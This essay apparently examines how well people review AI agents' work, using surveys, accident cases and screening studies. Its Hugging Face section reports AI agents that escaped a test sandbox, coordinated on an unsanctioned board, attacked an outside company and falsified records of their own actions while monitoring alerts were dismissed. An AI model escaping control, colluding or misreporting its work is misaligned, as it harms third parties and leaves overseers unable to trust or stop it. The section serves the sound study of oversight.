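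AI review was nearly universal at this company, and 78 per cent of respondents said it had improved their reviews, while 4 per cent said it had made them worse. They may be right, but the programmers in Dissanayake's experiment were almost as confident after missing a defect as after fixing one. People who used AI to review also reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, perhaps because those with the longest queues were the first to try it. After relying on AI, 46 per cent worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient.

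Only 9 per cent of the people invited responded, and those with complaints about code review may have been more likely to respond. The comparisons with the past rely on the memories of a few hundred people. Newman and colleagues chose their interviewees mostly for heavy review loads, and these interviewees complained about some things that survey respondents said had become less common, such as code authors ignoring reviewers' comments. The survey average may therefore understate the problem for the people who do most of the reviewing.

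In the survey, 56 per cent agreed that code review left them more mentally drained than before, and 24 per cent disagreed. In a study of 1,488 US workers, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) also linked overseeing AI to mental fatigue, and reported that perceived productivity fell when people used more than three AI tools. This doesn't establish a limit of three agents per reviewer, because an engineer can run ten agents from a single tool, and people who use many tools may have more fragmented jobs to begin with. The workers were describing their own fatigue and productivity, and BCG sells advice on adopting AI, so it has an interest in problems that better management could fix. Tired reviewers probably miss more, but neither survey measured that.

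### Stricter standards, more approvals

People say they are harder on AI-authored code than on a colleague's. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*. Most had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests, and 77.8 per cent of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common. The researchers then described several kinds of change that had passed the automatic tests and asked how likely respondents were to accept each without further explanation. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

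| Kind of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Added tests | 79% | 62% |
| Reorganising code without changing what it does | 52% | 20% |
| Performance improvement | 23% | 12% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The largest gap is for reorganised code. Suspicion is sensible there because the author claims that nothing has changed and the tests may miss a change. The gaps are probably too large, because the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned human explanation. Rahman and colleagues treat them as upper limits on the effect of authorship.

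Of the 200 respondents who gave a substantive answer about how their habits had changed, 62.5 per cent mentioned active checks, such as running the code themselves or inspecting the tests for missed cases. Many said they put off code changes that were vaguely described, or that were very large and not split up.

These answers are hard to reconcile with the logs. In the projects that Yu and colleagues studied, reviewers were approving agents' changes about 10 percentage points more often than human-written changes by June 2025. At He and colleagues' company, silent approvals multiplied as AI-authored work increasingly replaced human-authored work.

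The conflict may come partly from who took part and when. People who answer a long questionnaire about code review probably care about it more than most, and the logs from open-source projects are a year older than the surveys. The questionnaire also presented one change at a time, with no others waiting. An engineer can honestly say she would want an explanation for a reorganised payment module, but still approve one without asking at six in the evening when eleven changes are waiting.

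Or both may be accurate. Reviewers may apply a stricter standard to the changes they read properly while reading a smaller share of them. That would explain the extra comments on AI-authored changes in He and colleagues' data, as well as the falling share of changes with any human comment. Reviewers could then truthfully tell their company that they are strict with AI code, even though most of that code was not reviewed strictly.

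### Estimating the hit rate from a company's own records

None of these logs or surveys measures the share of faults that reviewers missed, but a company could estimate it by having other engineers re-examine a random sample of approved changes. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 changes and send back 50, of which 20 contain a real fault. Other engineers then examine 200 of the 950 approved changes without time pressure and find faults in 6. That rate of 3 per cent suggests that about 28 of the approved changes are faulty. The reviewers therefore caught 20 of roughly 48 faulty changes, or about 42 per cent.

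Because the sample is so small, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 66 per cent. The estimate is probably too high, because the second group will miss faults too. If they found only half of what was there, the true hit rate would be about 26 per cent.

The ordinary log makes such a sample more useful because it shows which approvals came without comment, which came at the end of a long run, and how many other changes were waiting. If the missed faults cluster among approvals given when the queue was long, the company has good reason to suspect that workload is a cause. If they are spread evenly across short and long queues, giving each reviewer fewer agents may not help much.

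## Cases in which a person was meant to catch the error

Workplace logs rarely show how many faults reviewers missed. Accident investigators start with a fault that somebody missed, and they can often find out who should have caught it, how long that person had and what they were looking at. But they learn little about how often the same person caught other faults.

### One operator and one car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, had the car's data, the operator's phone records and footage from a camera pointed at the operator. So the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) can describe the operator's behaviour almost second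 by second.

The operator sat in the driver's seat and had one car to supervise. This was a human-on-the-loop arrangement: Uber's software drove the car, and her job was to monitor the road and take over in an emergency. Uber told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and one foot over the brake. She had completed at least three weeks of training and had travelled the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, intoxication and inexperience as factors.

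The operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and react in time to prevent the crash.

Uber had left few other protections in place. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It treated her as a new object each time, so it never predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent but delayed braking for a second, partly to let the operator take over. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off during automated driving, because its radar and Uber's could interfere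 with each other. In simulations by Volvo, which built the car, the factory-fitted braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Watching television at the wheel can be both misconduct and complacency. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, a monitor is complacent if she looks less often than she should. Earlier in the trip, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. It is less certain that the car's good record made her complacent. The NTSB inferred that link from earlier research, including the 1993 gauge experiments, because video can't show why she looked away.

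The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little to counter complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two to one. One person had watched the road while the other took notes, but a new tablet made note-taking easier and Uber gave both jobs to the driver. Losing the second person probably mattered more than the extra work, because a colleague might have seen the pedestrian or reminded the driver to put her phone away. The driver told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data showed that she hadn't, so the note-taking didn't distract her at the critical moment.

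Uber could also have caught the habit earlier. Its cars had cameras, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, usually only after someone reported a problem. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash. She had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

A person can therefore fail to catch an error even when supervising only one system. In the gauge experiments, people with nothing else to do monitored well, but the experiments were short and the participants could not stream a television show. The operator had little else to do, night after night, and streamed one. The same could happen at a company that gives each engineer a single agent, especially if the engineer's job is to watch the agent work and it seldom needs intervention.

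### Insurance claims at 1.2 seconds each

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of the more than 300,000 claims they denied over two months in 2022, according to company documents obtained by ProPublica, an investigative news organisation. Cigna's system let the doctors reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file.

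That average adds up to about 100 hours of doctors' time for all 300,000 claims. The doctors seem to have approved lists of denials in bulk rather than glancing at each claim for a second. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor who told ProPublica that "it takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", which is a fifth of a second per claim.

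Cigna allowed much more time for other kinds of review. A later ProPublica investigation, republished by the doctors' group PNHP, found that Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to authorise a treatment in advance. Medical directors complained that they could not do a good job in that time. At four minutes each, the 300,000 claims would have taken 20,000 hours to review.

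Cigna's doctors failed as a check for a different reason from Uber's operator. The operator had a clear view of the road but looked away, while the doctors could complete every step the system required without seeing the medical record. A more attentive doctor would have caught little from a list of claims without opening the files. UK law doesn't apply here, but the doctors would probably fail the ICO's test of meaningful involvement because they did not consider the facts behind each decision. Becker's notes that many US states require medical directors to review patient files.

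Cigna (2023) replied that its PxDx software checks whether the diagnosis code on a claim is one that Cigna's published policies accept for that procedure, and that it is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. The company said that it used PxDx for common, relatively low-cost tests and treatments, and only after the patient had received them, so that nobody was denied care. In another statement, Cigna added that clinicians can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code.

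This reply has some merit. If the software only matches codes, most of its denials may follow the policy correctly, and a doctor who read every file might change few of them. The 1.2 seconds the doctors took doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong. But if the doctors had nothing to add, their approval was not a check, and patients who received an unexpected bill were left to find the errors. Whether the software counts as AI also makes no difference, because a reviewer who doesn't look will miss a simple program's errors just as easily.

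According to The Hospitalist, two members of Cigna's health plans have sued the company in federal court in California, accusing it of breaking state rules that require a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of claims. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable". The complaint repeats the figure of 1.2 seconds, but its claims are allegations, not a court's finding that the reviews were unlawful.

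### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). One of them locked shoppers out of checkout, account information and prices for six hours. A briefing note for a meeting about the problem, seen by the Financial Times (FT), described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault did widespread damage (Ars Technica, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, 2026). The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The FT reported that somebody later deleted the reference to AI.

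The FT also reported that a new rule would require a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. An earlier article in Fortune (2026) traces the rule to an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, while PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* traces it to the briefing note. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes the rule as already in force. All three articles rely on the FT, so they do not corroborate one another.

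Amazon disputed the story. It told Fortune that it had introduced no such requirement, that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the meeting was a regular weekly review.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A manager can propose a rule that the company never adopts, and Treadwell's email reportedly described guardrails to be put in place at the meeting. The counts may also cover different periods, since the briefing note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025 and Amazon may have counted only the recent incidents. "Involved AI" could also mean either that an agent wrote the faulty code or that an engineer asked a chatbot a question at some point.

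Either way, the outages are weak evidence about human review. They would show that review failed only if someone had examined a faulty change and let it through. The cause given in the note was "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established", which could equally mean that nobody had set up a suitable check. The episode is better evidence of how managers react to a failure. If the FT is right, at least one senior executive turned to sign-off within days, even though the company had laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025 and might have struggled to find enough reviewers.

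### Who was watching the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. Some of the AI agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them, which should have been isolated from one another, communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

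OpenAI relied on automated alerts and on staff who responded to them, rather than having a person approve each of these agents' actions. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives the dates on which people noticed something.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board |
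| 27 June | An alert about scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to the security test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An outage of the service that hosted the board, and signs that agents had taken administrator control of it | Staff took the service offline and blocked the flaws they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July |
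| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

The agents regained internet access on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the breach first and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a concerned customer, whether its own data was affected. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came about six days after the attack ended.

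A shortage of attention explains only part of this. On 27 June the monitoring worked, and the responders found out which test was responsible and that agents were using the message board. Someone then judged that the test could continue. That may have seemed reasonable, because even permitted behaviour looks like an attack in a test of hacking ability, so staff had good reason to expect a false alarm.

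One team had seen the message board in May and the responders knew of it in June, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know that it existed or why it mattered. They treated the outage as a security flaw, fixed it and let the tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

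Once the attack was under way, the agents produced far more than people could read. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and someone who spent ten seconds on each would have needed more than 190 hours. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, later had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Although they knew what had happened and where to look, they could not review it all unaided. They gave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. In at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of the record of their own actions.

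METR did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of what staff knew comes from OpenAI alone. The company says that its current monitoring, in which software reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate itself, after it had already studied the incident closely.

Another change is more directly relevant to the decision of 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test continued unless someone made a case for stopping it. Tired or hurried staff could still dismiss alerts too easily under the new rule.

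### A maintainer and robotaxi assistants

Reviewers do sometimes catch the error. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, an open-source maintainer rejected malicious code. This was an ordinary human-in-the-loop checkpoint, in which a project accepts a change only if a maintainer approves it, so a maintainer who has doubts can simply do nothing. Uber's car, by contrast, kept moving unless its operator intervened, and OpenAI's staff also had to intervene to stop the fault. Maintainers are also usually under no pressure to accept a stranger's contribution, unlike an engineer whose manager wants twice as many merged changes. However, one refusal doesn't show how often maintainers catch malicious code, and another maintainer might have accepted it.

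A robotaxi, such as one of Waymo's, drives itself but can stop and ask a remote assistant for help when it meets something it can't resolve, such as confusing roadworks. If a car drives for an hour between requests and each request takes a minute, the fan-out formula gives 60/1 + 1 = 61 cars per assistant, or about 30 if the company keeps assistants free half the time so that cars rarely wait. These figures are invented, but they show why one assistant can support far more cars than the engineer's six agents.

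Cummings and Mitchell's drones had to wait for someone to notice them, but a car that calls for help does not. The person who answers the call also starts with a specific question and doesn't have to watch an uneventful journey for hours.

But the car can request help only with problems that it detects. Uber's software didn't recognise the danger until 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to answer a call. A coding agent that has forgotten to subtract refunds has no reason to ask about them, so the reviewer will receive the faulty code as finished work. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack recognised that they were acting outside their task and went ahead anyway. Remote assistance is therefore a good model for work in which the system can detect when it is stuck and stop safely, but a poor one for catching confident mistakes or deliberate violations.

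### Why failures are easier to find than catches

Suppose the reviewers at a company catch 95 of every 100 serious faults. The five they miss may cause a crash, an outage or a lawsuit, which investigators and journalists then write about. The other 95 lead to a rejected pull request or a touch on the brake, which hardly anyone outside the company hears about. If the reviewers caught only half the faults, there would be more published cases, but they would look much the same. Readers therefore can't work out from published cases what share of faults reviewers catch, however many cases there are.

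Case reports can still disprove a general claim. A single well-documented crash is enough to show that one person can fail to monitor one machine. Case reports can also reveal causes that a log would not show, such as a closed patient file or a warning that never reached the right manager. But investigators know the outcome, and a signal that looks obvious to them may have been one of many when it arrived.

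Published failures are not typical of all failures. A death brings in federal investigators, and a six-hour outage at Amazon makes the news, but if a patient pays a bill that Cigna should have covered, the error may go unrecorded. Published cases therefore leave out missed errors that draw little attention as well as errors that reviewers caught, and it's hard to say which omission is larger.

A company can learn more about its reviewers by checking on them before anything goes wrong. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators who had broken its rule against phone use, even though it seldom checked the footage. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Regular checks of a random sample of trips would have shown how common phone use was while Uber was deciding whether each car still needed a second person.

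## Ways of keeping review effective, and how well they have tested

Airports test their baggage screeners before anything goes wrong, by showing them weapons that are not there and counting how many they find.

### Seeded errors

Airport security officers look at X-ray images of bags all day and rarely see a bomb or a gun. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. The officer then gets a message that the weapon was artificial if she flagged it, or that she missed something if she cleared the bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that this makes threats less rare, provides feedback the job otherwise lacks, and measures each officer's hit rate. At many airports, EU rules require officers who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain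 and pass a test before they screen bags again.

Because people miss more targets when targets are rare, seeding should help by making them more common. In an experiment reported in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 50 students searched for a letter T that appeared in a tenth of the displays. They found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed 250 ordinary displays with 50 extra ones that each contained a T and were followed by feedback. False alarms stayed very rare. In a version with eye tracking, seeding raised the hit rate from 68 to 76 per cent. The students inspected no more of each display than they did without seeding, but they looked first at shapes that resembled the letter seeded most often.

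Seeding known faults into reviewers' work mainly helps them find faults of the same kind. When students searched displays for two letters and every seeded display contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. Similarly, if a team seeds only changes that lack tests, its reviewers probably won't find more security holes.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got a less encouraging result when they compared seeding with double reading, in which two people read every image. Each person read about the same number of images under either method. Seeding raised the hit rate but also the number of false alarms, so people may only have become more willing to report a target. In one experiment, people took 23 seconds to decide that a target was absent with seeding, compared with 14 under double reading. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

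The two results do not necessarily conflict. Chen and Howe seeded so heavily that 44 per cent of displays contained a target, which might make anyone too ready to report one. They also had only 14 observers in each experiment. In the student experiments, false alarms were so rare that a small increase could have gone unnoticed.

Nobody can easily count the real weapons that airport officers miss, so the records mainly show how well officers find artificial ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues found a hit rate of 88 per cent at the airport they studied, but that figure may overstate the officers' skill. When 51 officers rated 600 seeded images, they judged that 34 per cent contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, and an officer who learns to spot these is partly detecting the software's mistakes. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024),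 in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, mention an undercover test in which officers missed more than 70 per cent of mock weapons and explosives. The testers presumably tried to hide those items well, so the figures are not comparable, but a company should be wary of assuming that its reviewers catch real problems as often as seeded ones.

A software team could copy the method without special equipment. Someone takes a sound change from an agent, adds a known fault, such as code that ignores refunds, and puts it in the ordinary queue under the agent's name. A list hidden from reviewers prevents the system from merging the faulty change. After deciding, the reviewer learns that the fault was planted. Somebody then reviews the original change again, because the planted fault may have distracted her from a real one. Airports take a similar precaution. *Time on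 task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a field study in which officers rescreened every bag that had an artificial threat.

Suppose the team plants 50 faults and its reviewers catch 30. The estimated hit rate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 46 to 72 per cent. If the reviewers also sent back 24 changes with real faults over the same period, there were probably about 24 / 0.6 = 40 real faults, of which 16 got through. Given the confidence interval, the number that got through could be anywhere from 9 to 28. These estimates assume that planted faults are about as hard to spot as real ones.

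Fifty planted faults are too few to judge individual reviewers. If ten reviewers get five each, a reviewer who catches three could have a true hit rate anywhere from 23 to 88 per cent. The team would learn more by planting half of the faults when the queue is short and half when it is long. If reviewers caught 19 of 25 with a short queue and 11 of 25 with a long one, workload would be a likely cause of the difference. A difference of 17 to 13 could easily be due to chance.

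The airport in Buser and colleagues' study planted a threat in about one image in 45. At that rate, a team needs 2,250 reviews to include 50 planted faults. Ten engineers who each review ten changes a day would complete them in just over a month. Reading the 50 faulty changes takes a little over three hours at 4 minutes each, and rechecking the originals takes as long again. Inventing believable faults probably takes longer than either. The larger limitation is that a team can plant only faults somebody has thought of, while a new version of an agent may fail in a way nobody has seen.

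### Judging before seeing the answer

A company can also change the order in which a reviewer works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends what it calls pre-commitment, in which the reviewer records her own view before she sees the AI system's recommendation. This is meant to prevent anchoring, where a person starts from an answer she has been given and adjusts it too little. It also leaves a record that the company can later compare with the outcome. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions, because they push people to think when they make a decision.

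Pre-commitment suits a diagnosis better than a pull request, because the code is the agent's answer and the reviewer has to read it. But the reviewer could still write down what the change should do before opening the agent's summary. An engineer who had noted that a charge and an equal refund should total zero would have had a test for the refund defect that some of Dissanayake's programmers missed.

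A Swedish breast-screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, used a similar order in a clinic. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI system's result. If the AI system's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading. But it also added a third reader, so the study cannot show how much of the gain came from having the radiologists judge first.

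Laboratory experiments on visual search are less encouraging. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes one in which people had to pick the item most like the target in every display, instead of saying whether a target was there. They often picked the real target, and they no longer missed more targets when targets were rare. A review process could similarly require the reviewer to name the most suspicious line in every change. But she would still have to decide whether that line is wrong, and when other researchers added a yes-or-no decision after the choice, people again missed more targets when targets were rare.

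Slowing people down does not seem to work either. Chen and Howe report that neither longer compulsory search times nor a request to confirm the answer reduced misses in difficult searches. An "Are you sure?" button would therefore probably catch little more than slips of the finger. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an AI system's explanations can be wrong or can anchor the reviewer's judgment, so it may be better to ask reviewers for their own reasons than to show them the system's.

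Judging first also takes time. If writing down an expectation adds 2 minutes to a 4-minute review, an engineer whose agents each run for 20 minutes can supervise about four instead of six. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. People turn off what annoys them, and a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions already start with permission checks switched off. A company can make the step compulsory, but then some reviewers will type the same sentence every time, like the operators Bainbridge described, who logged numbers without noticing them.

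### Monitoring the reviewers

Pre-commitment is one of more than 20 mechanisms that Mitchell and colleagues collect under six headings.

| Heading | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording a view first; choosing when to see the AI output; answering prompts such as "what evidence would change your mind?" |
| Decision design | Setting what an agent may do alone; reviewing related actions as a batch; checking routine properties automatically |
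| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review times, overrides and requests for evidence; planting known errors; auditing past decisions |
| Training and exercises | Doing the work regularly without AI; practising critical reading; learning to notice one's own lapses |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shifts |
| Role design | Choosing reviewers with expertise; keeping them separate from people who benefit from approval; removing output targets |

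The paper is a position paper and tests none of these methods. Most come from earlier research on automation, medicine or interface design. Mitchell and colleagues present two as new, and both are ways to detect when a reviewer's attention is slipping. The first tracks whether she asks for more information when the stakes rise, and the second tracks whether the agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as she shows signs of fatigue.

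The second idea is meant to help interrupt a possible feedback loop between reviewers and training. Companies often use people's approvals to evaluate and train AI systems. If a tired reviewer approves fluent summaries without checking them, training may reward agents for fluent summaries, which make the next reviewer less careful. Mitchell and colleagues would also use strategic friction and role design to interrupt this loop. They describe the loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened. A correlation between the agent's style and the reviewer's fatigue would not prove that the loop exists, since long and difficult tasks could affect both.

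Tracking requests for information could mislead in another way. Dissanayake's programmers nearly always made some extra check but still missed most silent defects, so a reviewer who asks many questions may be asking the wrong ones. Review times are just as ambiguous. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that shorter reviews with no change in approvals may be a sign of fading attention. But in Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' study, breast-screening experts sped up from 74 to 55 seconds per woman over a long session and detected just as many cancers.

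Planted errors are more informative than either measure because the company already knows the right answer. Mitchell and colleagues call them canaries and suggest that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also suggest testing the agent, for example by asking it to summarise a deliberately deleted file and checking whether it reports that it cannot. They acknowledge that all this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to assess performance. Reviewers who know that the company counts their overrides may also override sound work to look attentive.

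### Giving reviewers less to check

Unlike these measures, sending reviewers only the changes most likely to cause harm shortens the queue. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 50 faults and reviewers have about 33 hours. As in the earlier example, a 2-minute skim catches 40 per cent of faults and a 10-minute review catches 80 per cent. The reviewers can either skim all 1,000 changes or carefully read the 200 with the highest risk scores.

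| | Skim everything | Review the riskiest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Changes read | 1,000 | 200 |
| Minutes per change | 2 | 10 |
| Faults among the changes read | 50 | 35 |
| Faults caught | 20 | 28 |
| Faults merged | 30 | 22 |

Here the risk score puts 35 of the 50 faults into the riskiest fifth, and careful review of that fifth works better. The two approaches do equally well when the score puts half of the faults there, so a company needs to know how well its score works before relying on it. It can check by having reviewers read a random sample of the changes that the score passed over. Without that sample, the company won't see any of the faults in the low-risk group, and the score will look better than it is.

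In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose a system that also accounts for how busy the reviewer is. Their example is a sailor who watches for cyberattacks on a submarine while doing other work. The system would estimate the sailor's workload from the submarine's own data, such as its depth and the number of nearby vessels, and combine that estimate with the risk of each alert. It would then handle the alert automatically, ask for a check of the riskiest step, ask for a full review, or pass the alert to a team on shore. Fewer low-value alerts would reach the screen when the sailor is busier.

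The design is untested, and Conklin and colleagues call its central claim a hypothesis. They also recognize that handling more alerts automatically could make the sailor complacent about the rest. To counter this, the system would keep every hidden alert for later audit and occasionally require review of alerts it would normally handle itself. A software company could adopt both safeguards without measuring anyone's workload.

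Smaller changes should be easier to understand, and oversized ones were a common complaint in Newman and colleagues' survey, but none of the logs or surveys measures whether reviewers catch more faults when authors split their work. In visual search experiments, people miss more targets when targets are rare, and showing them the display one half at a time did not reduce those extra misses. Searching a screen of letters is only loosely comparable to reviewing code, though. Splitting can also hide problems, because two changes that look harmless separately may be dangerous together. For an agent's actions, Mitchell and colleagues instead recommend grouping them into a logical unit so that the reviewer can judge them together. A sensible change probably serves one complete purpose, such as adding refunds, however many lines that takes.

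The evidence on shifts and rotation is much better, and it partly contradicts the usual advice. European rules make airport officers stop screening after 20 minutes, a limit that seems to come from older vigilance research. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found no decline over 60 minutes of simulated screening, with or without breaks. In the later field study, Buser and colleagues let 22 officers screen in sessions of up to an hour over four months. Their hit rate on planted threats held steady when the flow of bags was low or average. When the flow was high, they sped up and missed more as the session went on. The officers could stop when they felt tired, and their average session lasted only 35 minutes, so the study doesn't show that anyone could keep going for an hour.

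An earlier study that Buser and colleagues describe found the same pattern. When officers had to judge more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94 to 87 per cent after half an hour, but it stayed level at a slower pace. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) confirmed with 642,035 planted threats and 1,482 officers that hit rates fell during a session, and more steeply under high load. These effects were small compared with the differences between officers. Working in a quiet room instead of at the checkpoint would raise a usual hit rate of 88 per cent by about one percentage point.

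Breast screening provides the strongest evidence against fixed time limits. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed mammograms from more than a million women, read by 360 experts who chose their own pace and breaks. The experts' detection of cancer did not change as they read mammograms from as many as 200 women without a break. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7 per cent at the start to 3.2 per cent by the end, so there were fewer false alarms. In part of the study, two experts read the same cases in opposite orders and both showed this pattern, which makes it unlikely that the difficult cases came first. However, a Norwegian study found a small drop in detected cancers, of about 5 per cent over the first 100 cases.

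Together, these studies suggest that a reviewer's control over her pace matters more than how long she reviews without a break. An engineer who can leave changes waiting resembles the breast-screening experts, and a compulsory break every 20 minutes would probably do little for her. If her agents' output or her manager sets the pace, she is more like an airport officer with a full belt, and limiting how many changes arrive per hour would help more than shortening her session. None of these studies tested the effects of reviewing the same agents for months, when rotating between reviewing and writing code might matter more.

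### Letting AI do part of the reading

The best test of routing by risk is the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). The trial randomly assigned women in a public screening programme to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists interpret the images.

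*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, summarises the results. Radiologists with AI support found 29 per cent more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women, up from 5.0 without it), while their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. False positives did not rise significantly. Most of the additional cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The panel interprets this as a real benefit, not just the discovery of cancers that would never have caused harm.

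In the final results, the AI group had 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, which are cancers that come to light between screening rounds, after a woman has received an all-clear. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial was designed to show that AI support was no worse than double reading, so the safer conclusion is that AI support saved work without increasing the number of missed cancers. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening finds, rose significantly. The panel reports an increase of 6.7 per cent but does not specify whether it means percentage points. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly given an all-clear, was 98.5 per cent.

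The MASAI trial is the strongest evidence for automated review. It assigned patients at random, took place in ordinary practice, and ran long enough to count what the readers had missed. It also makes the results from Taib and colleagues, who had deliberately chosen many cases that the AI got wrong, less alarming. In MASAI, the benefit of the software's help evidently outweighed any harm from following its mistakes.

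Still, every woman in the trial had at least one human reader. A 44 per cent cut in readings is about what would follow if 88 per cent of examinations went to one radiologist instead of two. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, by contrast, 32 per cent of changes received no human review.

AI code review also differs from mammography in that the reviewer may share the training, and therefore the blind spots, of the agent that wrote the code. If both misread a request in the same way, the reviewer will wrongly confirm that the code does what was asked.

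Tumours also change slowly, whereas a company may replace its coding agent several times a year. Even in mammography, an update changes what a score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian data. The older version gave its top score to 87 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 94 per cent. Both gave it to only about 45 per cent of interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, so more than half of those would have gone to a single reader under the Swedish rule.

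Finally, the number of pull requests can rise when review becomes quicker, unlike the number of women who need screening. A company that saves 44 per cent of its reviewers' time may run more agents, which puts the reviewers back under the same pressure, with fewer of them looking at each change.

### Setting limits instead of approving actions

MASAI kept a person on every case, but some security engineers think that people should stop approving an agent's individual actions altogether. Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, makes this case in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He compares the approver to an emergency room nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day but gradually stops after weeks of false ones. People asked to approve one agent action after another do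 well at first, he says, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

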